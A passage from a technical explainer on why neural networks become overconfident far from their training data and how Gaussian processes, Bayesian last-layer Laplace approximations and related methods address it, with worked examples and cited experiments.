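Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the matrix mostly passes on the directions in which the training features lie. Suppose the last layer sets the gap between two class scores to twice the first feature and ignores the second. A familiar image with features (3, 0.2) has a gap of 6 and a confidence of 99.8%. An unfamiliar image with features (0.5, 3) has about the same magnitude, but a gap of only 1 and a confidence of 73%. This shrinkage accumulates over many layers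 until the biases account for most of the output.

Kang and colleagues observed the shrinkage in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also computed the networks' output with the input to one of the final layers set to zero, so that only the biases contributed. This output was close to the best constant prediction.

### The optimiser's part

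Gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices that ignore most directions, although many other matrices would give the training data an equally high likelihood. Kang and colleagues analyse an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, applied to deep ReLU networks without biases. Earlier theory had shown that this process favours networks that separate the training classes by a given margin with the smallest possible weights. In deep and wide networks, such solutions have layers close to rank one, so each layer passes on little more than a single direction. Kang and colleagues prove that if an input's features fall outside that direction at any layer, the final output is small.

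They only conjecture that unfamiliar inputs fall outside it. The theory also does not fully determine which constant the predictions approach. When a single bias is added at the end, it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary. This matches the class frequencies only if those points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

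Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift. Adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, produced stronger signals than ordinary images and moved predictions away from the constant. The second exception occurred in a network that estimates age from face photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, towards older ages. They suspect that the network treats rough texture as wrinkles.

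Whether the constant is a safe prediction depends on the loss. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so predictions that drift towards it lead the system to abstain. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label.

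### Two meanings of "far"

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that "far from the training data" has two meanings in this debate. In the ReLU theorem, an input is far away because someone has multiplied it by a large number. In most image experiments, it is an unfamiliar picture of ordinary brightness. Leaving out the bias, the score for class i is

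‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

where z is the vector of last-layer features, wᵢ holds the weights for class i, and θᵢ is the angle between them. Magnifying an input makes ‖z‖ grow without limit. For unfamiliar pictures, Pearce and colleagues find that ‖z‖ tends to be smaller than usual and that z tends to align less well with every class.

The same network can therefore be moderately confident on one unfamiliar input and nearly certain on another. The unfamiliar image in the earlier example had a score gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by ten also multiplies the gap by ten, which raises the confidence to 99.995%.

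Low confidence is a fairly useful sign that an image is unfamiliar. Researchers usually measure how useful with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Pearce and colleagues report that plain softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points.

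They also tested how the last layer affects this. They trained small networks on three MNIST digits, with the last-layer weights either frozen in various arrangements or left free to train, then showed them images of clothing. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on digits, but only evenly spaced or freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for detecting clothing. The other arrangements also had a higher log loss on the digits. In this case, maximum likelihood favoured the networks that behaved better on unfamiliar inputs, although its objective included no such inputs.

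Pearce and colleagues attribute failures of softmax confidence on images more to overlap than to extrapolation. Overlap occurs when the last-layer features of an unfamiliar image resemble those of a training image. So the ReLU theorem is probably not the main explanation for the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers. Starting from a pre-trained network reduces overlap.

### Hospital records

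Extreme values are a more practical concern in tables of measurements, where a column can contain numbers of any size. Suppose someone enters a body temperature of 98.6 °F into a column that should be in Celsius, with a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The usual standardisation turns the entry into 88, meaning 88 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation adds 0.1 to the score gap, the mistake adds 8.8, which is enough to raise a predicted probability from 50% to 99.98%.

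Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (*Trust Issues*, 2020) tested this kind of corruption on two large sets of American intensive-care records. Their models used 588 features from a patient's first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set and checked whether the models' uncertainty distinguished the corrupted records from the originals. For most models, the AUROC fell to well below 50% as the multiplier grew, which means they were more confident about the corrupted records than about the originals. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging an ordinary ensemble of networks prevented this.

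More realistic changes were also hard to detect. Ulmer and colleagues removed certain groups of patients from the training data, then tested the models on them. Except for newborns, whose measurements differ most from other patients', the models' uncertainty did not reliably show that a patient came from a missing group. For emergency admissions, detection was barely better than guessing. The mortality predictions for these patients were also worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for the best models on the general test set.

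Drift towards a constant wouldn't necessarily help here. About 13% of the patients in the first dataset died, so the best constant prediction is a 13% risk of death, or 87% confidence in survival. That might well pass a simple confidence threshold, even for a patient unlike any in the records.

A year later, Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* gave a theoretical explanation for the scaling results. It extended the ReLU theorem from magnifying the whole input to magnifying a single feature. Confidence still tends to 1 if, in the final region, every class score depends on every feature and no two classes have the same slope for the magnified feature. The paper's experiments used only synthetic data with two features, and about 6% of the points plotted for one network lay in a region that broke the first requirement. The paper also proved that if each network in a group of ReLU networks meets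 the first requirement, common uncertainty scores computed from the group settle at fixed values as the feature grows. An ensemble's uncertainty may therefore level off at a high value, but it can't keep rising as the input becomes more extreme.

### Newer architectures and random seeds

Many current networks, including transformers, use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for each input and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), which removes the difference in scale. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the class scores after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence can't tend to 1. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, doesn't bound the scores this way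 because it rescales by statistics from the training data.

A bound on the scores still permits very high confidence, because a gap of 10 between the scores of two classes gives 99.995%. Many transformers replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation called the GELU. The two functions are nearly identical for large inputs, so a GELU network without layer normalisation would probably behave much like a ReLU network, but Ulmer and Cinà did not prove this. They also note that arguments about ever larger inputs don't work for categorical features. Such arguments therefore don't apply to the text that a language model takes as input, because words can't be scaled up.

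Rashid and colleagues also tested ordinary image classifiers on random images multiplied by 10,000. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the real test images also accepted 99.4% to 100% of these random images, depending on the training set.

Their results for another type of network show how much can depend on chance. These networks had an extra class for "none of the above", which Rashid and colleagues trained on unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the networks accepted an average of 20% of magnified images as familiar over five training runs, with an error bar of 20 points. If the error bar is a standard error, four runs rejecting every magnified image and one accepting them all would give exactly these figures. For images moved a long way in a random direction, the figures were 40% and 24.5 points, which would correspond to three runs rejecting every image and two accepting them all.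 The runs had the same data, architecture and loss, and presumably differed only in their random seeds.

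## The case for Gaussian processes

Advocates of Gaussian processes argue that since some assumption has to determine a model's uncertainty away from the data, people should choose it deliberately instead of leaving it to the architecture or a random seed. They also think this assumption should be about functions. Neal (1994) holds that a prior on a network's weights matters because of the prior over functions it implies. In *Gaussian Processes*, a lecture to machine-learning students, Wilson (2026) says that inference would ideally work directly on functions.

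### A distribution over functions

A function has values at infinitely many inputs, so we can't write down a probability for it as we would for a coin's bias. A Gaussian process instead specifies a distribution for each finite set of values. *Regression*, the second chapter of Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams's 2006 textbook, defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the function values f(x), one for each input x.

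A mean function and a kernel define a Gaussian process. The mean m(x) is the prior guess at input x, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so the prior variance at x is k(x, x). If f(x) is the expected temperature on date x, evaluating the mean on 4 March, 5 March and 1 July gives a vector of three numbers, and evaluating the kernel on each pair of these dates gives a 3 × 3 covariance matrix. A function of two inputs is a valid kernel if no matrix built this way implies a negative variance. Adding a fourth date doesn't change the distribution for the other three, so to make a prediction one can ignore every input except the training inputs and the new one.

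The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length scale. Function values at inputs a tenth of a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation falls to 0.61 at one length scale and 0.011 at three. Functions drawn from this prior vary smoothly around the mean. The kernel therefore determines how much an observation at one input should affect predictions at another, which the likelihood does not determine.

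### Conditioning on the data

Suppose each of n observations yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the prior mean of f is zero. A nonzero prior mean can be subtracted from the observations and added back to the prediction. Let f* be the value of f at a new input x*, and k** its prior variance. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the vector of kernel values between x* and each training input. The observations have covariance matrix K + σ²I, because independent noise adds σ² to each observation's variance and leaves the covariances between observations unchanged.

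The posterior follows from one trick. Subtract the weighted sum k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y from f*. The covariance between what remains and the observations is

k*ᵀ − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(K + σ²I) = 0

For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the observations carry no information about the remainder. Once y is known, f* is a known number plus a Gaussian remainder with mean zero. Its posterior is therefore Gaussian, with

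mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k** − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

In the mean, k* gives more weight to observations at related inputs, while the inverse matrix discounts observations that are noisy or repeat one another. Ten thermometers in the same garden count for much less than ten spread across the city. In the variance, k** is the uncertainty before any data, and the second term is the amount that the observations remove. This amount is never negative, and it is zero if x* is unrelated to every training input. The variance for a new noisy reading, rather than for f* itself, is larger by σ².

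The variance depends on where the observations are but not on their values. A surveyor can therefore calculate how uncertain a map will be before drilling any boreholes. But a very surprising reading doesn't make the model less certain, as long as the kernel stays fixed. More data never increases the variance. *Regression* notes that this is true for Gaussian priors with Gaussian noise but not for Bayesian models in general.

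The mean is also a sum of n kernel functions, one centred on each training input. With a squared-exponential kernel, it has the same form as the scores of the RBF network described earlier and fades to zero in the same way, but the Gaussian process adds a variance.

### One observation, three priors

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 0, with noise variance 0.01. Consider three priors:

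- The squared-exponential prior has s = 1 and ℓ = 1.
- The line prior is f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, where the intercept and slope are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Wilson uses the same example to show how a distribution over parameters induces one over functions. Its kernel is 1 + xx′.
- The bump prior is f(x) = w exp(−x²/2), a single bump whose height w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Its kernel is exp(−x²/2) exp(−x′²/2).

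With one observation, the matrices are single numbers. All three kernels have k(0, 0) = 1, so K + σ²I is 1.01. The posterior mean at x is k(x, 0)/1.01, and the variance is k(x, x) − k(x, 0)²/1.01. At x = 0, the variance is 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099 for all three kernels. At x = 3, the variance under the line prior is 10 − 1/1.01 = 9.01.

| Prior | Mean at x = 0 | Variance at x = 0 | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 | 95% interval at x = 3 |
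|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 0.9999 | −1.95 to 1.97 |
| Line | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 9.01 | −4.89 to 6.87 |
| Bump | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 0.000001 | 0.009 to 0.013 |

We can't use the observation to choose between these priors, because its marginal likelihood is the same under all of them. The squared-exponential and bump priors also give the same posterior mean at every input, so their fitted curves look identical, but their posterior variances at x = 3 differ by a factor of about 800,000.

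The squared-exponential kernel is stationary, meaning it depends only on the difference between two inputs. Its correlations approach zero far from the data, so the posterior returns to the prior mean and variance. The length scale determines how far from the data this happens. At x = 3, the variance is 0.9999 for a length scale of 1, 0.64 for 3 and 0.10 for 10.

Suppose someone who knows Toronto's climate gives the expected high a prior mean of 13 °C, a standard deviation of 10 °C and a length scale of 30 days. The first week of March is about four length scales before 1 July, so the March readings have almost no effect on the July forecast. The forecast is 13 °C, with a standard deviation of about 11 °C once the daily noise of 5 °C is included. A July high of 27 °C would be only 1.25 standard deviations from that mean. This forecast is far more useful than the straight line's 126 °C ± 113,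 but nearly all of the information in it came from the prior.

Under the line prior, by contrast, the variance after the observation is x² + 0.0099, which grows without limit away from x = 0 because a reading there gives no information about the slope. This prior suits someone who expects a trend to continue at an unknown rate, while a stationary prior is better for a quantity expected to stay within a familiar range.

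### Where the bumps run out

The bump prior's variance at x = 3 is tiny even before the observation, only 0.00012, because every function under this prior is nearly zero that far out. Few people would choose this assumption deliberately, but a popular Bayesian method has it built in.

Tipping introduced the relevance vector machine in 2001. It centres a bump-shaped function on each training input and gives each bump's height a Gaussian prior with its own variance. Training maximises the marginal likelihood over those variances, which drives many of them to zero and removes the corresponding bumps. Predictions then take little computation because few bumps remain. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) show in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* that far from the remaining bumps, the predicted mean goes to zero and the variance falls to the noise level, so the model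 is most certain where it has no data.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela trace this to a degenerate prior, one built from a finite number M of basis functions. Once M suitable values of the function are known exactly, they determine all its other values. Basis functions that reach further don't solve the problem. The researchers tried functions that grow without limit away from their centres, and the uncertainty still didn't grow reliably away from the data.

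The line prior is also degenerate, with M = 2, although its uncertainty fans out at first. A second reading at x = 1, with the same noise, cuts the predictive variance at x = 3 from 9.01 to 0.13 under the line prior, but only from 0.9999 to 0.97 under the squared-exponential prior. Fanning out protects against overconfidence only until the data determine the slope, as they did in the earlier case with ten thousand readings for each day of the March week.

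One remedy is to place a bump exp(−(x − c)²/2λ²) at every centre c along the whole input axis, with independent random heights. Integrating the product of a bump's values at x and x′ over c gives a kernel proportional to exp(−(x − x′)²/4λ²), which is the squared-exponential kernel with length scale √2 λ. However far x is from the data, there are bumps near it whose heights the data haven't constrained. More generally, *Regression* explains that every valid kernel corresponds to a linear model with a possibly infinite set of basis functions.

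Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also tested a repair that needs less computation. It adds one extra bump centred on the input where the model is making a prediction, and sets the prior variance of the bump's height to the variance of the training outputs. They compared the original machine, the repaired one and a squared-exponential Gaussian process on Boston house prices (13 inputs, about 455 training examples) and on data from a robot arm (8 inputs, 2,000 training examples). Lower scores are better on every measure, and log loss can be negative here because probability densities can exceed one.

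| Model | House prices: squared error | House prices: log loss | Robot arm: squared error | Robot arm: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | 0.138 | 0.469 | 0.0043 | −1.22 |
| With the extra bump | 0.135 | 0.408 | 0.0040 | −1.33 |
| Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.219 | 0.0024 | −1.74 |

For house prices, the extra bump made no significant difference to the squared error but clearly reduced the log loss, as expected if the main fault was in the variances. The Gaussian process did much better on both measures, so part of its lower log loss must come from better means. The comparison is weaker evidence about predictions far from the data, because the test and training examples came from the same datasets. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela don't recommend the repaired machine for practical use, because it needs the whole training set at prediction time and so loses the speed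 that deleting bumps was meant to provide.

The same fault is harder to notice in classification. If the bump function gives the score for rain, then far from the data the model is almost certain that the score is zero, and it forecasts a 50% chance of rain. A model with a very uncertain score centred on zero would also forecast 50%, even though the chance of rain on the unfamiliar morning would be as unknown to it as the bias of the coin that nobody has tossed. The first model is as sure of the 50% chance as it would be for the fair coin.

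### Coverage when the prior is right

Gaussian-process prediction assumes, as Williams states in *Computing with infinite networks*, that the data come from a function drawn from the prior, with independent Gaussian noise added. If this assumption is true, a 95% credible interval, meaning a range to which the posterior assigns 95% probability, contains the function's value exactly 95% of the time at every input, observed or not.

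For any dataset D, the posterior is the true conditional distribution of f(x) given D, so the 95% posterior interval contains f(x) with probability 95%. Because this holds for every dataset, the average over datasets is also 95%.

This proof doesn't use the distribution of inputs, p(x), so the Bayesian guarantee, unlike calibration or conformal coverage, applies to each input separately, including those with p(x) = 0. It also holds for non-Gaussian priors. In the warning-light example, someone who thinks every value of q₁ between 0 and 1 is equally likely would give a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.975. Across many stations whose values of q₁ really are spread evenly over that range, the interval would contain the true value 95% of the time.

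The guarantee averages over functions instead of inputs. If a thousand stations each have their own curve drawn from the squared-exponential prior and one reading at x = 0, about 950 of their 95% intervals at x = 3 will contain the true value. But if one station's curve is about 1 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 3, its interval at x = 3 will miss the true value, and repeating the reading at x = 0 will not correct this.

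A guarantee for the one function that actually exists, which a critic might prefer, is nearly useless at unobserved inputs. The station's records have the same distribution whatever q₁ is, so an interval that contains q₁ 95% of the time for every possible q₁ must contain each value between 0 and 1 at least 95% of the time. Its average width is then at least 0.95. If the unknown quantity had no upper or lower limit, the average width would be infinite. A narrower interval requires an assumption about how the unobserved part relates to the observed part, or about which values are plausible. The need for such an assumption is probably the best argument for a prior over functions.

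Each interval in the three-prior table has exact coverage for functions drawn from its own prior. If the function came from the squared-exponential prior instead, the bump prior's interval at x = 3 would contain the function's value there only about 0.2% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds only if the kernel is correct. The proof also doesn't cover the usual practice of fitting the kernel to the same data.

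### From gold mines to wide networks

Gaussian-process prediction is much older than machine learning. *Regression* traces related work on time series to the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele in 1880, and the basic theory to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s. In mining, Danie Krige wanted to estimate the distribution of gold in a South African reef from a few boreholes, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the theory and named it kriging after Krige. Because boreholes are expensive, mining engineers need to estimate the grade of the rock between them and how uncertain each estimate is. They can do this because nearby rock tends to have similar grades.

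In 1978 Anthony O'Hagan presented the two posterior formulas as a general method of regression. He also showed how to combine a Gaussian process with a trend whose coefficients are uncertain. If the trend is h(x)ᵀβ, where h(x) lists chosen functions such as 1 and x, and β has a Gaussian prior with covariance matrix B, the combined kernel is

k(x, x′) + h(x)ᵀB h(x′)

The trend lets the model extrapolate. With a stationary k, the first term keeps the model uncertain far from the data even after the data have determined the trend, whereas the line prior became certain there. By 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues were using Gaussian processes in place of slow computer simulations. In one case they predicted a timing error in a circuit from the widths of six transistors.

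The link to neural networks came from Neal, who asked what happens to the prior over functions as a network gets wider. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(x)

Each unit's output hⱼ(x) depends on its own random input weights. Let the bias b be Gaussian with variance σ_b², and let the output weights vⱼ be independent with mean zero and variance ω²/H. At any finite set of inputs, the list of function values is then the bias plus a sum of H independent lists with the same distribution. If the units' outputs are bounded, the central limit theorem makes the sum jointly Gaussian as H grows. The limit is a Gaussian process with kernel

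k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x)h(x′)]

where E is the average over a unit's random input weights. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that the same argument applies to deeper networks, one hidden layer at a time.

An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior is a Gaussian process, whereas the same network trained by maximum likelihood would seem likely to overfit. Williams found formulas for two of the resulting kernels. These kernels make it possible to predict with an infinite network using the two posterior formulas, which he remarks may be easier than working with a finite network. In his experiments on problems with one input, finite Bayesian networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like the infinite network, although sometimes ten seemed to be enough.

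Williams's kernel for S-shaped hidden units implies unusual behaviour far from the data. With one input, unit variances for the input weights and for ω², and no output bias, it is

k(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2(1 + xx′) / √((3 + 2x²)(3 + 2x′²)) ]

Under this prior, a single reading at x = 10 with noise variance 0.01 reduces the variance at x = 100 from 0.99 to 0.09. Most of the hidden units have levelled off by x = 10, so the function hardly changes beyond that point. The variance far from the data therefore stays well below its prior value instead of returning to it or growing indefinitely. This low variance is justified only if the true relation also levels off.

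His other kernel is for a network whose hidden units are bumps, with centres drawn from a Gaussian around the origin. Far from the origin there are almost no bumps, so the prior variance approaches zero and the model is again falsely certain. A prior must allow for variation at the inputs of interest, and having infinitely many hidden units doesn't ensure that by itself.

The infinite limit also has a drawback. Neal points out that each output weight shrinks to zero, so no individual hidden unit matters. With heavier-tailed priors on the weights, such as a Cauchy distribution, some units keep a large effect and can represent features found in the data. But the limit is then no longer a Gaussian process, and Neal knows of no feasible way to compute with it directly. This is one reason to keep using actual networks.

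Inspired by Neal's result, Williams and Rasmussen presented Gaussian-process regression to machine-learning researchers in 1996 as a method in its own right, and described how to optimise the kernel's parameters.

### The cubic cost

The main practical objection to Gaussian processes is the amount of computation they require. The posterior formulas require factorising the n × n matrix K + σ²I. *Regression* puts this at n³/6 operations, plus about n²/2 for the variance at each new input. For 10,000 observations, the factorisation takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, which a modern computer can do in seconds. For a million observations, it takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷, and the matrix alone fills 8 terabytes in double precision. Each new setting of the kernel's parameters requires another factorisation.

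In the textbook's example, the task was to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements of the arm's position and motion. The exact method was already inconvenient with 44,484 training examples, so Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation based on 4,096 of them. The approximation's squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the outputs, compared with 4.0% for a method that fits many local linear models and 7.5% for ordinary linear regression.

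Current methods reduce the computation mainly by simplifying the covariance matrix. Low-rank methods approximate the dependence between n observations using m representative inputs, which takes roughly nm² operations. With m = 1,000, a million observations take about 10¹² operations. Other methods rely on the fact that distant observations often add little. Covariance tapering sets the covariance between sufficiently distant inputs to zero. The Vecchia approximation orders the observations and treats each one as depending only on a few of its predecessors, usually its nearest neighbours. With 30 neighbours each, a million observations take around 3 × 10¹⁰ operations. Some recent methods combine the two approaches, using a low-rank part for broad patterns and a local part for the remaining detail.

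A low-rank kernel is degenerate, however large n is. If the original kernel is a squared exponential, the approximate prior variance falls to zero far from the representative inputs, as it did for the single bump. Adding the missing variance back at each new input restores the prior variance to k(x, x), which takes almost no computation.

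## The case for uncertainty over network weights

Networks owe much of their accuracy on images and text to features they learn from data. Researchers on Bayesian neural networks don't want to give up these features for a fixed kernel. They blame overconfidence far from the data mainly on using a single setting of the weights, which also made the MAP line's prediction of the July temperature overconfident. So they put a distribution over the weights of an ordinary network. The strongest version of this view is that even a crude distribution over only the last layer is enough.

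The approach goes back to David MacKay, who published practical Bayesian methods for neural networks in 1992. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, credit him with showing experimentally that Bayesian neural networks become uncertain in regions without training data, and set out to prove when this happens.

### The Laplace approximation

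The exact posterior over a network's weights is intractable, so MacKay replaced it with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. At that point the log posterior has zero slope. A second-order Taylor expansion around it therefore contains only a constant and a quadratic term, and the exponential of that quadratic is a Gaussian. For a network with two classes, the method has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with weight decay, to get the MAP weights.
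2. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total log loss at those weights. The curvature is high in directions where a small change to the weights would make the fit much worse.
3. Add the curvature of the prior, which is 1/τ² in every direction for a Gaussian prior with variance τ², and invert the sum. The covariance of the weights is Σ = (H + I/τ²)⁻¹.
4. At a new input, compute the logit m (the score for wet minus the score for dry) and its gradient g with respect to the weights. To first order, changing the weights by Δ changes the logit by gᵀΔ, so the logit has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v = gᵀΣg.

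The forecast is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. MacKay used an approximation. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The curve Φ(√(π/8) a) is close to sigmoid(a) and has the same slope at zero. Its average over a Gaussian is easy to compute, because it is the probability that one Gaussian variable is smaller than another. Converting back to a sigmoid gives

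probability of rain ≈ sigmoid(z), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

When v = 0, this is the ordinary forecast. As v grows, z shrinks towards zero and the forecast moves towards 50%. Since z always has the same sign as m, the predicted class stays the same, and so does the network's accuracy.

In the earlier model with two mornings of humidity data, the forecast was sigmoid(wx), and a prior with variance one gave w = 0.67. The curvature there is 0.45 from the data plus 1 from the prior, so w has a variance of 1/1.45 = 0.69. The logit at x therefore has a variance of 0.69x², which grows as x moves away from zero.

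| Humidity reading x | Forecast from the MAP estimate | Forecast from the Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 66% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% |

### Why confidence levels off below certainty

The last column stops rising because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. A ReLU network is linear in its outermost regions, so if one multiplies an input by a large δ, m grows in proportion to δ. A small change to the weights tilts that linear function, and the effect of the tilt on the logit also grows in proportion to δ. If m is roughly aδ and v is roughly bδ², then as δ increases

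z → a / √(πb/8) ≈ 1.6 a/√b

The limiting confidence depends only on a/√b, the number of standard deviations between the slope and zero. It is about 83% at one standard deviation and more than 99% at three. A distribution over the weights therefore rules out complete certainty but still permits very high confidence.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian distribution over all the weights. They also prove it when only the last layer has a distribution and the earlier layers stay fixed, which amounts to Bayesian logistic regression on the features of a trained network. Let μ be the vector of mean last-layer weights and λ the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. Then

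limiting confidence ≤ sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

The proof uses the fact that, far from the data, the last layer's features are approximately δu for some fixed vector u. The mean of the logit is then at most δ‖μ‖‖u‖ in absolute value, and its variance is at least δ²λ‖u‖². Both δ and ‖u‖ cancel in the ratio that gives z. The bound for all layers has the same form, with an extra factor for how strongly the weights affect the network's slope in its outermost region.

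This bound can be very loose. If the mean weights have length 1 and the best-determined direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, it guarantees only that confidence stays below 99.99999%. The bound also gets weaker as data accumulate, because λ shrinks. The line prior had a similar weakness, since its uncertainty no longer fanned out much once the data had determined the slope.

The theorem does not use Bayes's rule. Any Gaussian over the weights with some variance in every direction keeps the limiting confidence below 1, whether or not it resembles the posterior. Being "a bit Bayesian" is therefore enough to avoid certainty, but the theorem does not show that the limiting confidence is right.

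### Choosing the prior variance

In principle, the strength of the weight decay fixes the prior variance τ². In practice, people often tune τ² after training and keep the MAP weights fixed. Kristiadi and colleagues show that raising τ² in this way never increases confidence at any input. In the humidity model, with w held at 0.67, the confidence far from the data approaches 97% if τ² is 0.1, 79% if it is 1 and 67% if it is 100. Raising τ² further makes almost no difference, because the two observations alone limit the variance of w to 2.2.

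A large τ² also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, where high confidence may be justified. The usual compromise is the value that maximizes the likelihood of held-out data, but these data contain only familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add a second criterion that rewards high uncertainty on images of random noise. This makes τ² more a setting fitted to examples of unfamiliar inputs than a belief stated in advance.

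### Tests on magnified noise

For their two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues picked the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets. The unfamiliar inputs were random noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100. The table gives average confidence over ten runs, where 50% means complete uncertainty.

| Classes from | MAP: test images | MAP: noise | Last-layer Laplace: test images | Last-layer Laplace: noise |
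|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling noise from test images rose from 11% to 99.5%. But confidence on the test images fell by about 20 points or more in every row, although the predicted classes stayed the same. A network that separates two digits is almost certainly right more than 79% of the time, so the Laplace version is probably underconfident there. The test was also favourable because the researchers had tuned τ² on the same kind of noise.

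The theorems cover only two classes, but the method often worked with more. It reduced the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 98.7% to 17.4%, while confidence on ordinary test images fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%. On MNIST, confidence on the magnified noise stayed at 99.9%, though a Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced it to 56%. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar pictures of normal brightness. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

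The last-layer version takes little computation. It took 23 seconds to fit on CIFAR-10. Predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and about 150 for the all-layer version. It needs no retraining, so anyone with a trained classifier can add it.

### Adding infinitely many units

The confidence limit can be too high because v grows only quadratically with distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the network's finite number of units and propose adding infinitely many more.

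Consider a single input x and a unit that outputs max(0, x − c), which is zero up to a bend at c and then rises. If its output weight has variance s², the unit adds s²(x − c)² to the variance of the logit at any x beyond the bend. Far out, K such units add about Ks²x², which is quadratic. Now suppose that there are bends all along the axis from zero outwards, with the weights scaled so that s² is the contribution per unit of length. The total variance at x is

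s² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s²x³/3

Predictions further from the data depend on more and more units whose weights the data haven't constrained. The squared-exponential kernel avoids false certainty for the same reason, because it corresponds to a model with bump-shaped basis functions everywhere.

If the mean of the logit is m = 2δ, we can see the effect of the faster growth by comparing a variance of 4δ² with one of 4δ³.

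| Distance δ | Point estimate | v = 4δ² | v = 4δ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 78% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 62% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 54% |

With quadratic growth, confidence still rises slightly with distance before it levels off. With cubic growth, z shrinks like 1/√δ and confidence tends to 50%. For a network with C classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class probability tends to 1/C.

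The infinite set of units is a Gaussian process with mean zero, and mirror-image units cover negative inputs. For multidimensional inputs, the kernel is an average over the dimensions. The process has zero variance at the origin and very little nearby, so once the data are centred and rescaled, adding it to a trained Bayesian network hardly changes the predictions near the data. The network does not need retraining. The approximate posterior is the network's posterior plus the Gaussian process prior.

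The added variance depends on distance from the origin, not from the nearest training point, so an unfamiliar input in a gap between two clusters of data would receive almost none. To improve predictions closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to the features in each hidden layer, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the origin. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the kernel on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. They attribute this trade-off to each layer's kernel having only one adjustable constant, which can't be both large for outliers and small for training data close to them.

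### Several networks instead of one Gaussian

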